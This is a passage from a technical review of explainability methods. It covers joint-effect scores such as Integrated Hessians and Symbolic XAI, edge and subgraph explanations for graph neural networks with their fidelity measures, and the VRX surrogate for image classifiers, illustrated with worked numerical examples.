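Janizek and colleagues illustrate the method with a network whose output is high if exactly one of two features is present and low otherwise. The simple formula x + y − 2xy behaves the same way. When both features are present, the gradient for x along the line from the baseline is 1 − 2α, which averages 0. Integrated Gradients therefore gives both features 0, as it does when neither is present. The second derivative is −2 everywhere and αβ averages one quarter, so Γ(x, y) and Γ(y, x) are both −0.5, which shows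 the conflict between the features.

The sizes of these terms are easier to misread than their signs. The four-output difference for this formula is −2, but the two joint terms sum to −1. The other −1 is split between the terms that each feature has with itself, which lowers each of them from 1, the effect of either feature alone, to 0.5. Janizek and colleagues call this term the main effect of a feature, and a reader could easily mistake it for the feature's effect on its own.

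Many networks are built from ReLU units, which output 0 for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. Such a network consists of flat pieces, so its second derivatives are 0 wherever they exist, and a program that used them directly would report no joint effects. Janizek and colleagues replace each ReLU with SoftPlus, a rounded version of it, without retraining the network. They cite a proof that this changes the outputs and first-order scores very little. The joint effects still belong to the smoothed network, so it is worth checking that its outputs match those of the original.

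Janizek and colleagues tested Integrated Hessians on data with known joint effects. They drew 10 independent features, built the target from 20 of the 45 possible pairs, and trained a network whose predictions correlated with the target at over 0.99. They then removed the highest-ranked pairs, retrained the network, and measured how quickly the error grew. In the text, they report that Integrated Hessians did better than every other method on all five types of interaction they tried, but in the caption of the only comparison plotted in the main paper, they make an exception for the sampled Shapley interaction index. That index was far slower, and they estimated that with 500 features and 1,000 inputs it would need 1,000 hours even with only 200 samples. Because the network is retrained, the test partly measures which pairs carry information in the data. The result applies to the original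 network only because that network fitted the data so closely.

The method can show why two text classifiers give different predictions. DistilBERT, a pretrained language model, classified "this movie was not bad" as positive with 98.2% confidence, while a smaller network trained from scratch classified it as negative with 97.6% confidence. In DistilBERT, "not" and "bad" had a positive joint effect. In the smaller network, most joint effects were negative, including that of "movie" and "bad".

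### Symbolic XAI: scores for "A and B" or "A and not B"

Integrated Hessians scores only pairs of features. Symbolic XAI, by Schnake and colleagues, splits the model's output into one piece for every set of features, then adds up the pieces that match a logical statement, called a query.

The piece for a set L is the part of the output that requires all the features in L and no others. Game theorists call it the Harsanyi dividend:

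μ(L) = Σ (−1)^(|L| − |S|) · f(only the features in S present)

The sum runs over all subsets S of L, and the method assumes that the output is 0 when nothing is present. For a single word, the piece is the output for that word alone. For a pair, it is the four-output difference with everything else absent. The invented classifier gives these pieces:

| Words present | Output | Piece for exactly this set |
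|---|---|---|
| not | −1 | −1 |
| very | 0 | 0 |
| good | 2 | 2 |
| not, very | −1 | 0 |
| not, good | −2 | −3 |
| very, good | 3 | 1 |
| not, very, good | −2 | −1 |

The pieces add up to −2, the output for the full sentence. To score the query "not AND good", we add −3 and −1, the pieces for all sets that contain both words, and get −4. For "good AND NOT not", we add 2 and 1, the pieces for all sets that contain "good" but lack "not", and get 3.

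Removing "good" from the sentence raises the output from −2 to −1, so its removal score is −1, which makes "good" look mildly negative. The score is negative because it is the sum of 3, the effect of "good" when "not" is absent, and −4, its joint effect with "not".

When every piece has a weight of 1, as here, the scores can be found without computing the pieces. The score for "A AND B" is the four-output difference with all other features present, and the score for "A AND NOT B" is the output with only B removed minus the output with both A and B removed. Schnake and colleagues also offer weights that make the scores for a chosen list of queries add up to the output. If the list consists of the single features, these scores are the Shapley values.

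A second way to compute the pieces extends layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output backwards through the network and divides it among the inputs. The extended version scores whole paths, each a sequence of features through the layers, and the piece for a set of features is the sum of the scores of all paths that visit exactly those features. This avoids running the classifier on damaged inputs, but the result depends on the rules for dividing the output. In a real sentiment model, the largest pieces this method gave for "not very good" belonged to "not" with "good" and to all three words together.

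The methods give four different values for the joint effect of "not" and "good". Integrated Hessians treats each word as a continuous variable that goes from 0 to 1.

| Method | Joint effect of "not" and "good" |
|---|---|
| Harsanyi dividend ("very" absent) | −3 |
| Shapley interaction index | −3.5 |
| Symbolic XAI query "not AND good", weight 1 ("very" present) | −4 |
| Integrated Hessians | −0.86 in each order, −1.72 in total |

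### A worked case: sentences with "but"

Users may not know which query to ask, so Schnake and colleagues also search for the query that best correlates with the pieces. To keep the search feasible, they compute pieces only for sets of up to four features, which is still 6,195 sets for a 20-word sentence. They tested the search on film reviews of the form "A but B", in which B has the sentiment of the whole sentence and A has the opposite sentiment. For "Strange it is, but delightfully so", the best query was "delightfully AND NOT (strange it is)". Across 36 sentences, the best query excluded words from A in 93.5% of cases and included words from B in 83.9%.

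Schnake and colleagues conclude that the model ignores A. As a check, they gave it only the part after "but" in 410 sentences, and its accuracy fell only from 84.63% to 84.39%. This evidence is not conclusive. The query could also exclude A because the words of A count against the predicted class. The accuracy check has a similar problem, since B was chosen to have the right sentiment and any competent model should do well on B alone. A more direct test would keep B and replace A with a clause of the opposite sentiment. If the class score stays the same, the model ignores A.

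A joint effect can also be small. In a model that recognises facial expressions, the query "eyes AND mouth" had little influence on the two example faces, one happy and one sad. The mouth without the eyes mattered more for the happy face, and the eyes without the mouth mattered more for the sad one, so scoring the two features separately loses little here.

The chemistry example is closer to a case where single scores fail. A network predicted the energy of a molecule as a hydrogen atom moved from one oxygen atom to another. The scores for "oxygen AND hydrogen" had a strong linear correlation with a textbook formula for the energy between two atoms, while those for the oxygen atoms alone had none. The correlation makes the pair scores chemically plausible but doesn't test them against the network, which might have reached its accurate energies in another way.

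Schnake and colleagues tested their scores on a sentiment model by removing words one at a time to push the output as low as possible. The average output during removal was −0.39 for Symbolic XAI, 0.14 for ordinary relevance propagation and 3.91 for a random order. However, Symbolic XAI took the words already removed into account when choosing the next one, whereas the other methods ranked the words once at the start. When its pieces are computed by removal, its score for "NOT these words" is the model's output without them. Some of its advantage may come from choosing step by step, and a fair comparison would let the other methods update their rankings too.

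### Single words, pairs and spans compared

*Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2024) gives the broadest comparison for judging whether scoring combinations of features makes explanations more faithful. It appeared at a conference in 2025. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reprints the study with its scientific content unchanged, so it doesn't provide independent evidence.

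Sun and colleagues used two tasks that require a model to relate two texts. In SNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In FEVER, it does the same for a claim and a piece of evidence. They trained two language models, BERT and BART, and scored single words, pairs of words with one from each text, and pairs of longer spans. Each kind of explanation came in three versions, based on Shapley values, attention weights and integrated gradients, which makes 12 cases across the two tasks and two models.

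Faithfulness was measured by comprehensiveness, which is how often the predicted class changes after the top-ranked words are removed, and sufficiency, which is how often it stays the same when only those words are kept. Because a pair of spans contains more words than one word, the number of words was matched across all three kinds of explanation.

Which type of feature was most faithful depended on the measure. Single words had the best comprehensiveness in 7 of the 12 cases and pairs in the other 5, but on sufficiency, spans came first in 7 cases and single words in 3. Sun and colleagues suggest that spans include words the model doesn't need, which lowers comprehensiveness, but also keep enough context for the text to make sense when only the spans remain, which helps sufficiency. On FEVER, single words consistently beat randomly chosen words on sufficiency, while pairs and spans struggled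 to do so. The paper's formula for sufficiency makes higher values better, but the captions of its detailed plots say that lower is better, so anyone who relies on these results should check the code.

Words taken from pairs and spans generally matched human annotations more closely than single-word explanations did. For BERT on FEVER with integrated gradients, agreement was 72.2% for spans, 70.5% for pairs and 61.1% for single words. In most cases, spans were also the most useful for training a second model to predict the first one's answers, with gains of up to 7.9 points in F1 score. Explanations can do well on both measures without being faithful to the model.

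Sun and colleagues' comparison doesn't test joint effects directly, because it breaks every pair or span into its words and deletes those words together. A pair can pass because one of its words matters a lot, even if the two have no joint effect. The scores often don't measure joint effects either. An attention weight between two words is not a four-output difference, and the score for a pair of spans is the average over the word pairs it contains. The comparison is good evidence about which words to highlight, but it can't show whether a score for "not" with "bad" is right.

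### Phrase scores in a hate-speech model

A result from Barcelona seems to favour combinations more clearly. Ballestero Ribó (2025), in *Explaining Word Interactions Using Integrated Directional Gradients*, trained BERT to separate hateful from normal social media posts and reached an accuracy of 0.903 on 1,376 test posts. He then scored the phrases in each post's grammatical tree and reported high faithfulness for these scores. In the table, higher is better in both columns:

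| What has the score | Method | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | SHAP | 0.13 | 0.73 |
| Words | Integrated Gradients | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Words | Integrated Directional Gradients | 0.08 | 0.68 |
| Phrases | Integrated Directional Gradients | 0.13 | 0.72 |

The phrase scores did better than the same method's word scores, but no better than SHAP's scores for single words. These results therefore don't contradict Sun and colleagues, even if we accept the reported numbers.

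The measures share names but aren't comparable. Sun and colleagues count changes of class and delete the same number of words for each kind of explanation. Ballestero Ribó measures the drop in probability after deleting everything with a score above a threshold, averages over all thresholds, and doesn't match the number of words. This favours long phrases. At the top of the tree, the whole post is one phrase with a score of 1, so at every threshold the test either deletes the entire post or keeps all of it, which makes sufficiency perfect by construction. Ballestero Ribó recognises that long phrases inflate the results and gives the upper levels less weight, but the amounts of text remain unequal.

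A more basic problem is that the method doesn't isolate joint effects. For each phrase, it integrates the gradient in the direction of all the phrase's words at once. The result is the sum of the words' Integrated Gradients scores divided by a length. For the function x + y, whose inputs don't interact, the pair gets 2/√2 = 1.41, while its four-output difference is 0. The method then takes absolute values, rescales them, and adds up the values of all the smaller phrases inside each phrase. The final score may reasonably measure a phrase's importance, but a high score isn't evidence that the phrase's words interact.

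### Joint effects and arrangements

Even a correct joint-effect score can't show that a model uses a particular arrangement of features. Suppose two classifiers both rate "The film was not bad" as positive. One adds points whenever "not" and "bad" occur anywhere in the text, and the other adds the same points only if "not" comes directly before "bad". If we replace "not", "bad", both or neither with a neutral placeholder, the two classifiers can give the same four outputs and so the same joint effect. They differ on "The film was not good, it was bad", which contains both words but puts "not" before "good". To tell the classifiers apart, we need to keep the words and change their order.

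Deleting a word, as Schnake and colleagues did in their removal test, also changes the arrangement of the remaining words. For example, deleting "very" from "not very good" puts "not" next to "good". The four-output difference can't separate the effect of the new arrangement from the effect of losing the word. Replacing the word with a placeholder keeps the other words in position, but the model may react to the placeholder itself.

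A joint effect of 0 doesn't rule out that the classifier uses the features' arrangement. A teapot classifier might subtract 4 points when a picture has both a spout and a handle, and add 4 if the spout is on the right. For a teapot that faces right, the joint effect would be 0, yet moving the spout to the other side would lower the score by 4 points.

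## Scoring the edges of a graph that a model classifies

A graph neural network classifies inputs made of nodes and edges, such as a molecule with its atoms and bonds. Each node starts with features, such as an atom's chemical element. In each layer, a node receives messages from its neighbours along the edges, combines them, and updates its features. After two layers, its features depend on nodes up to two edges away. To classify the whole graph, the network pools the final features of all the nodes.

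Edges are part of the network's input, so we can test their scores by deleting edges and checking how the network's output changes. This is easier than testing a score for an arrangement. The same test works for attacks and supports between arguments, but when the graph network is a surrogate for an image classifier, deleting edges tests only the surrogate.

In nitromethane, a carbon atom (C) is bonded to three hydrogen atoms (H) and a nitrogen atom (N), and the nitrogen is bonded to two oxygen atoms (O). Suppose a network gives this molecule a 0.90 probability of being mutagenic, or able to cause mutations (the probabilities here are invented). Removing one N–O bond lowers the probability to 0.80, and removing one C–H bond raises it to 0.93, so the removal scores are 0.10 and −0.03. Removing both N–O bonds lowers the probability by 0.60, to 0.30, because either bond alone keeps it high.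 Scoring edges one at a time misses most of that drop, which is one reason to look for sets of edges instead.

### GNNExplainer: learning which edges to keep

GNNExplainer, the method by Ying and colleagues, looks for a small set of edges that is enough for the network's prediction. Six bonds form only 64 sets, but 20 bonds form more than a million. The program therefore gives every edge an adjustable value between 0 and 1, called a mask, and tunes all the values together:

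1. It assigns each edge a number m. The logistic function turns m into a mask value between 0 and 1.
2. It multiplies each edge by its mask value and runs the trained network, whose own weights stay fixed.
3. It computes a loss, which is low if the network still predicts the class and the mask is small.
4. It changes the numbers m slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the process for 100 to 300 rounds.
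5. It discards edges with low values and keeps a connected piece of what remains.

The loss is

loss = −log P(class | masked graph) + 0.005 · (sum of the mask values) + other penalties

For nitromethane, the first term is 0.105 with all bonds present. Removing one C–H bond lowers it to 0.073 and lowers the size penalty by 0.005, if that penalty counts each bond once, so both changes favor a lower mask value for that bond. Removing one N–O bond raises the first term to 0.223, an increase much larger than the 0.005 drop in the size penalty. One of the other penalties pushes mask values towards 0 or 1. Another, with a weight of 0.5, uses the graph's Laplacian, a matrix that records which nodes are linked.

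A second mask covers the node features. It has one value per feature, shared by all nodes in the explanation, so it can indicate that the chemical element matters but not at which atom. Multiplying a feature by 0 would hide nothing if its value were already 0, even when that 0 is informative. Ying and colleagues instead blend the node's own value x with a value z drawn from the data:

masked feature = z + (x − z) · (mask value)

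A mask value of 1 leaves x unchanged, and a value of 0 replaces it with z. This mask scores features, and the edge mask scores relations.

### What a mask value of 0.8 means

An edge with a mask value of 0.8 carried 80% of its normal weight when the program stopped. Ying and colleagues also interpret the mask value as the probability that the edge appears in a random subgraph, where each edge is included independently. But the program runs the network once on a graph with fractional edges instead of averaging its outputs over many subgraphs with whole edges. Replacing the average with a single run requires a convexity assumption that, as they acknowledge, neural networks don't satisfy. They defend the shortcut by the quality of the explanations it found in their experiments.

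The value of 0.8 doesn't mean that deleting the edge would lower the output by 80%, or by twice as much as deleting an edge with a value of 0.4. Mask values also have no sign, so the C–H bond, which counts slightly against the class, and a bond that the network ignores would both get low values, and only deleting each bond would show the difference.

An edge's score may also change when the program runs again. Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (*What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, 2026) ran GNNExplainer five times on each graph from different starting points, with 100 rounds per run. The edge rankings from these runs often correlated only weakly. In a separate pilot, they couldn't confirm a stable ranking even with 1,600 rounds. A difference between 0.8 and 0.7 in a single run therefore deserves little weight, and a user should at least check that the top edges stay the same across several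 runs.

### Scoring paths and subgraphs

A mask gives each bond one value, although the messages that the bond carries can go on to different atoms. *Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks* (2020) introduced GNN-LRP, which scores each route, called a walk, separately. A walk is a sequence of nodes, with one node for each layer, including the input. In a two-layer network, for example, a walk can go from oxygen to nitrogen and then to carbon.

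The method works backwards, using layer-wise relevance propagation, which Symbolic XAI also builds on. It takes the share of the output that belongs to carbon in the last layer, then the part of that share that came from nitrogen, then the part of that amount that came from oxygen. The final amount is the walk's score. *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing* (2026) describes a version of the rule for dividing the output that first multiplies positive weights by 1 + γ, so changing γ can change the scores.

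The number of walks grows quickly with the number of layers. If each atom also passes a message to itself, nitromethane has 61 walks in a two-layer network and 193 in a three-layer one. *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2026) presents algorithms that find the highest-scoring walks in polynomial time, where earlier searches took exponential time. The search is exact for walks through single neurons and approximate for walks through nodes.

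Scores for walks are harder to test than scores for single edges. Deleting an N–O bond removes every walk that uses it, so no change to the molecule can remove the walk from oxygen to nitrogen to carbon and leave the other walks through that bond intact. One can instead test the total effect of the bond, or intervene inside the network at a particular layer.

SubgraphX, from *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* (2021), scores connected groups of nodes. It treats a group, such as the nitrogen and both oxygens, as one player and estimates its Shapley value. To save time, it considers only interactions within the range that messages can travel, and it uses a tree search to choose which groups to try next. The score captures the joint effect of the group's members, including the redundancy of the two N–O bonds, but doesn't divide that effect among the bonds.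 Because SubgraphX selects nodes, its explanation includes every edge between the selected nodes. Di Mauro and colleagues note that its output can't be compared directly with a ranking of edges.

### Output drop and output kept

Two measures are in common use for judging a set of high-scoring edges: the output drop after the set's removal and the output kept when only the set remains. They are the graph versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, write them as differences from the original probability:

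Fid₊ = P(full graph) − P(graph without the explanation)

Fid₋ = P(full graph) − P(explanation alone)

A good explanation has a high Fid₊ and a low Fid₋. The names come from "fidelity", but neither measure has anything to do with the agreement between a surrogate and a classifier. For nitromethane, the invented network gives these results:

| Explanation | Probability without it | Fid₊ | Probability with it alone | Fid₋ |
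|---|---|---|---|---|
| One N–O bond | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Both N–O bonds | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Both N–O bonds and the C–N bond | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| All six bonds | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.00 |

The full molecule scores best on both measures, although it explains nothing. Zheng and colleagues note that this limitation is inherent in the measures and that their own improved versions share it. *BAGEL* (2022), a benchmark for graph explanations, also treats small size as a separate requirement. Methods can therefore be compared fairly only when their explanations have the same number of edges.

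When only the two N–O bonds are kept, the network's output falls from 0.90 to 0.60, perhaps because the network also relies on the C–N bond. But it was never trained on molecules with four of their six bonds missing, so the drop may instead be a poor response to an unfamiliar input. Zheng and colleagues raise this concern about MUTAG, a set of molecules in which the accepted explanation for mutagenicity, the nitro group, has only two edges. They propose removing a small random share of the edges at a time, about 10% in their experiments, and averaging the results. This keeps the altered graphs closer to those the network was trained on.

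### Two ways to remove an edge

Even deleting one edge is ambiguous. We can remove the edge or set its message to 0, and the results can differ because the number of neighbours can affect how a node weights their messages. Suppose a nitrogen atom averages the messages it receives, and carbon sends 3 while each of two oxygens sends 6. The average is 5. If we remove both N–O bonds, only carbon's message remains and the average falls by 2, to 3. If we keep the bonds but set their messages to 0, the average falls by 4, to (3 + 0 + 0)/3 = 1.

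Di Mauro and colleagues call these changes structural deletion and message suppression. They prove that both give the same output in networks that add up messages with fixed weights, such as GIN. The outputs can differ in GCNs, which adjust for the number of neighbours, and in GATv2 networks, which divide attention among the neighbours.

To see how much this affects evaluations, they built two rankings of the edges with Integrated Gradients, one for each kind of removal, and tested both rankings under both kinds. They trained 40 networks for each combination of data set and network type, and measured the drop in the class score as they removed the top-ranked edges. In 9 of the 11 GCN and GATv2 combinations they could analyse, each ranking produced the larger drop under the kind of removal it was built for. In the GIN networks, the two kinds of removal agreed to within rounding error. One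 method may therefore beat another only because its designer and the evaluator removed edges in the same way.

How edges are removed also matters for GNNExplainer. In PyTorch Geometric, a widely used library, its mask scales the messages after the adjustment for neighbours, which corresponds to message suppression. Di Mauro and colleagues kept each GNNExplainer ranking fixed and changed only how the test removed edges. The drop in the class score differed in 7 of the 11 combinations, and message suppression gave the larger drop in 5 of those 7. On one data set of artificial graphs, message suppression gave the larger drop in the class score but the smaller drop in probability.

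The right way to remove a bond depends on the question. Structural deletion shows how the network would classify the molecule without the bond, even though the resulting molecule may be chemically implausible. Testing whether the network uses the information sent along the bond requires message suppression. Most graph networks also store each bond as two arrows, one in each direction. Removing only one leaves half of the connection in place, so an evaluation should state whether it removes arrows or whole bonds.

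### Benchmarks with planted motifs

Early evaluations avoided these difficulties by using graphs built with a known answer. In one benchmark, Ying and colleagues attached 80 small "houses", each made of five nodes, to a random graph of 300 nodes. The network had to classify each node as the top, middle or bottom of a house, or as outside any house. An explainer did well if it gave the edges of these planted patterns, called motifs, higher scores than the other edges. Across four benchmarks of this kind, GNNExplainer was on average 17.1% more accurate than gradients and attention weights. Its largest gain, 43.0%, came on trees with attached grids.

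These results helped to establish the method in 2019, but they show only that its scores match the motif, which may not be what the network uses. Faber and colleagues made this objection in 2021, and *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) recounts it. Suppose every graph contains either a house or a ring. A network can classify the graphs by detecting only rings and defaulting to "house" through a constant added to the class score. The edges of a house then contribute nothing to the classification, but the benchmark would still give a higher score to an explainer that highlights them than to one that correctly leaves them out. We can check for this by deleting the house and seeing whether the network still outputs "house".

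Faber and colleagues also warned that trivial methods, such as always selecting a node's nearest neighbours, can find some motifs, and that a poorly trained network may have no sensible reasoning to find. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) adds that on some benchmarks even choosing a random node or edge can recover the expected explanation. It introduces ShapeGGen, a generator of artificial graphs designed to avoid these problems. A random ranking is still a useful control, and *Probing GNN Explainers* (2021) included one in its comparison of methods.

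The planted answer can also contain more edges than the prediction requires. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) found that for several types of node in the house benchmark, a square or a triangle led to the correct prediction about as reliably as the whole house. An explainer that returned only the triangle would have lost points for leaving out unnecessary edges.

The same doubt applies to the most encouraging result for Zheng and colleagues' gentler measures. They took the planted motif as the correct explanation, damaged it by removing some edges and adding others, and checked whether each measure got worse as the damage increased. For Fid₊, the ideal rank correlation with the damage is −1. On GCN networks, the standard version's correlation was −0.92 on one data set, −0.19 on MUTAG, and slightly positive on the other two. The version that removes about 10% of the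 explanation's edges had a correlation of −0.99 or better on all four. For GIN networks on the trees with grids, however, both versions had a correlation of +1.00, so the most damaged explanations got the highest scores. The experiment shows that gentler removal usually tracks closeness to the motif better, but whether it also reflects how the network classifies depends on whether the network uses the motif.

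### Explanations that pass without explaining

Fid₊ can also fail to penalise an explanation for including irrelevant edges. *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2025) describes a chain of nodes and a one-layer network that classifies the node at one end. Only the neighbouring node can affect the result. An explanation containing only the edge between these two nodes gets the same Fid₊ as one containing the entire chain, because removing either disconnects the end node. Randomly removing a fixed share of the explanation has the same weakness.

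Azzolin and colleagues suggest removing a fixed number of edges instead, so that each irrelevant edge in the explanation lowers the chance of removing a relevant one. They tested this on GSAT, a network that selects part of the graph as its own explanation. When they enlarged the explanation from the top 30% of edges to the top 90%, their measure fell from 54 to 34, while the random-share version of Fid₊ rose from 18 to 21.

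They also prove that two versions of the same measure can disagree as widely as the scale permits if each allows different changes to the graph. The effect was smaller in their experiment, which compared GSAT with two similar networks, LECI and CIGA, by how stable the output stayed when they changed the rest of the graph. LECI led GSAT by 81 to 78 when they could replace the rest with part of another graph and also delete edges. GSAT led by 84 to 82 when they could only delete edges. These gaps are about as large as the variation between training runs, so the proof is a better reason for caution than the reversal in the ranking.

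Azzolin and colleagues prove that perfectly faithful explanations of ordinary injective graph networks are uninformative. A network is injective if different inputs always lead to different outputs, so changing any part of the graph that message passing reaches changes the output. An explanation is perfectly faithful only if changes outside it don't affect the output, so it has to include everything that message passing reaches. Tolerating small changes in the output avoids this problem, but someone has to choose the tolerance.

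A short and correct explanation can fail in the opposite way. Suppose a network calls a molecule mutagenic if it contains at least one nitro group, and a molecule has two. One group is enough to explain the class, but removing it doesn't change the class because the other remains. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) measures faithfulness as the harmonic mean of the scores from the two kinds of test, which is 0 if either score is 0, and proves that on some tasks minimal explanations have a faithfulness of 0. This matters if the reader wants all the causes, but not if one sufficient reason is enough.

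The most serious failures occur in networks that produce their own explanations. In these networks, one part selects nodes or edges and another part classifies the graph from that selection. In *GNN Explanations that Do Not Explain and How to Find Them*, Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026) built graphs of red and blue nodes, where the more common colour determines the class. Every graph also contains one green and one violet node, which carry no information about the class. The selecting part can count the red and blue nodes, then pass on only the green node for one class and only the violet node for the other. The classifying part then predicts the correct class from the colour of the node it receives, even though that node, which is the whole explanation, is irrelevant to the class.

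Fid₋ can fail to detect this. If only the green node remains, the counts of red and blue are tied at zero. A network that chooses green in a tie then gives the same answer, so the explanation appears sufficient. Azzolin and colleagues therefore test many graphs between the explanation alone and the full graph, for example the green node with only some of the blue ones. Their test, EST, rejects an explanation if any of these graphs changes the predicted class.

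Such explanations also arose in ordinary training. DIR, a network limited to selecting 1% of each graph, classified 98.0% of the coloured graphs correctly while highlighting green and violet nodes. EST rejected 70.2% of its explanations, while Fid₋ rejected only 27.7%. The standard measures also often failed to reject misleading explanations from networks that Azzolin and colleagues had trained to produce them. Their experiments scored nodes, but they state that the analysis also applies to edge scores.

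EST may reject a faithful explanation because one of the intermediate graphs is unlike anything in the training data, and it can't detect irrelevant parts added to a sufficient explanation. On a dataset of sentences converted to graphs, it rejected none of GSAT's explanations because GSAT returned the entire graph each time.

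## Scoring image parts and their arrangement through a second network

An image classifier takes pixels as input, so there are no graph edges to delete. Visual Reasoning Explanation (VRX), which Ge and colleagues presented in 2021, therefore turns each image into graphs, with image parts as nodes and their positions on the edges. It then trains a graph network on these graphs to give the same outputs as the classifier. VRX computes every score on this second network, which is a surrogate model, so a score can be wrong because it misdescribes the surrogate or because the surrogate differs from the classifier.

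Graphs of image parts are older than VRX. *A survey on Concept-based Approaches For Model Improvement* (2024) describes one that Zhang and colleagues learned from a trained network. Its edges record which part patterns respond together and how they are arranged in space, whereas an edge score in VRX is meant to measure how much a relation contributed to a class.

### From an image to several graphs

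VRX first finds concepts for each class that the user wants explained. *A Graphical Framework for Knowledge Exchange between Humans and Neural Networks*, an undated manuscript on a successor system, follows the same procedure and describes it in detail. The program takes 50 to 100 images of the class and uses Grad-CAM, a gradient-based heatmap, to discard most of the background. It cuts the rest into patches, and an inner layer of the classifier turns each patch into a vector. Each cluster of patches with similar vectors is a candidate concept, such as a wheel. A sensitivity measure like TCAV ranks the candidates. The top four become the concepts of the class, each stored as the average vector of its patches.

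The program then cuts a new image into patches and compares their vectors with the stored averages. In *The two-way knowledge interaction interface between humans and neural networks*, He, Shen and colleagues (2024) count a patch as a concept if its distance from the average is below a threshold. If no patch is close enough, the successor system inserts a dummy node whose features all equal a small constant. The program repeats the matching for every class, so with the classes fire engine, ambulance and school bus, one photograph gives up to three graphs, one for each candidate class.

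Each graph has four nodes and 12 directed edges, one from every node to every other. An edge starts with four numbers, the coordinates of the two patches it connects. It also has a trainable weight that controls how strongly one concept affects another. *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022), a review of concept methods, describes these two attributes as spatial and semantic relationships. The weight is specific to the class and the same for every image, so it isn't a contribution score for any particular prediction.

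The second network, g, receives the graphs h₁ to hₙ for the n classes. Training minimises the difference between its output and that of the classifier F for the same image I:

loss = ‖ σ(g(h₁, …, hₙ)) − σ(F(I)) ‖₁

Here σ normalises the outputs. The loss doesn't include the correct label, so g learns to reproduce the classifier's mistakes as well as its correct answers. To imitate Xception, a network for classifying photographs, Ge and colleagues used 400 training images and 900 test images per class.

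### One formula for parts and relations

The second network has two stages. The first, G, has three layers of message passing, which shorten each node's vector from 2,048 numbers to 32 and turn the four numbers on each edge into five. G then joins a graph's node and edge vectors into one vector, the embedding. In the supplement to their paper, Ge and colleagues give its length as 188, which is consistent with four nodes and 12 edges (4 × 32 + 12 × 5 = 188). The successor manuscript gives the general formula as 32 times the number of nodes plus 5 times the number of edges. The second stage, E, is a single linear layer that maps the n embeddings to one output per class.

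The score of a graph h is the gradient of a class output y with respect to the embedding, multiplied by the embedding itself:

α = ∂y/∂G(h)

s = αᵀG(h)

The second line is a sum of 188 products, one for each number in the embedding. The spout's score is the sum of the 32 products that belong to its node, and an edge's score is the sum of the five that belong to that edge. The same formula therefore gives parts and relations signed scores in the same units.

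The table shows an invented embedding for the earlier teapot, shortened to two numbers per node and one per edge:

| Piece of the embedding | Values | Gradient | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spout | 2, 1 | 1.5, −1 | 2 |
| Handle | 1, 3 | 2, −1 | −1 |
| Edge from spout to handle | 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Edge from handle to spout | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The scores add up to 5. The relation between the spout and the handle gets 4 of these points, split between two directed edges, so a reader who looks at only one edge would underestimate the relation.

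The architecture has further properties that Ge and colleagues don't discuss. Because E is linear, α is a set of fixed weights, so the scores from all the graphs, plus a constant, add up exactly to the second network's class output. The graph for "vase" can contribute to the output for "teapot", so a full explanation of one class includes the pieces of every graph. The successor system replaces E with four layers, so an exact sum is no longer guaranteed.

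The formula also has an implicit baseline of 0. A piece's score is the amount the output would lose if all of that piece's numbers in the embedding became 0. Removing the spout from the photograph has a different effect, because the dummy node that replaces a missing spout still passes through the layers of G, and its embedding need not be 0. A part that is absent from the picture can therefore have a positive or negative score.

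Another limit is that the loss compares only normalised outputs. If σ is the softmax, adding the same amount to every class output leaves the loss unchanged. Training therefore constrains the difference between the spout's scores for "teapot" and "vase" but doesn't determine the size of the "teapot" score itself, so the difference is safer to report.

### Where the credit for position goes

G mixes information from nodes and edges before the formula separates them. G's messages carry both node and edge features, so by the end the 32 numbers for the spout can include information about where the handle is. Ge and colleagues don't report this as a result, but it follows from the equations that the division of credit between parts and arrangement depends on the design of the second network.

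In the table for the invented teapot, the spout scores 2 and the two edges together score 4. A different second network could add the 4 points for "spout right of handle" to the spout's own vector during message passing, so that the spout scores 6 and the edges score 0. Both networks could give the same output for every image, and they would then agree with the classifier equally well by any measure. An edge score near 0 therefore doesn't show that the arrangement is unimportant, even to the second network.

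The coordinates raise a separate problem, because an edge carries the absolute positions of both patches and a network can learn to use only one of them. If teapots in the training images usually have the spout near the right border, the edge can get a high score from the spout's position alone, wherever the handle is. Shifting the whole teapot to the left would then lower the score, although the spout would still be right of the handle. Edges that carried only the difference between the positions would avoid this ambiguity.

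### Tests with patches, poses and wheels

For models that take graphs as input, *Distill n' Explain* (2023) proves an upper bound on how unfaithful a surrogate's explanation can be to the original model. The bound depends on the surrogate's error in imitating the original. Its definition of faithfulness involves adding noise to a node's features or rewiring its edges, and both models can take the altered graph as input. In VRX, only the second network can, so the bound doesn't apply directly, and evidence of faithfulness has to come from changing images and running the classifier on them.

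Ge and colleagues used VRX's scores to choose which patches to replace in 119 images that the classifier had misclassified, then checked whether the classifier now gave the correct class. For comparison, they tried random patches and swapped concepts that already had good scores.

| Change to the 119 images | Still wrong | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement guided by VRX | 5 | 114 |
| Random patches | 117 | 2 |
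| Swapping good concepts | 115 | 4 |

This is the best evidence that VRX reveals something about the original classifier, because the predictions that changed were the classifier's own. The difference between 114 and 2 is far too large to be due to chance. However, pasting a typical part of the correct class over a misleading one may help almost anywhere in the object. A closer comparison would paste equally typical parts in places that VRX doesn't single out. If those corrected far fewer images, the corrections could be attributed to VRX's scores.

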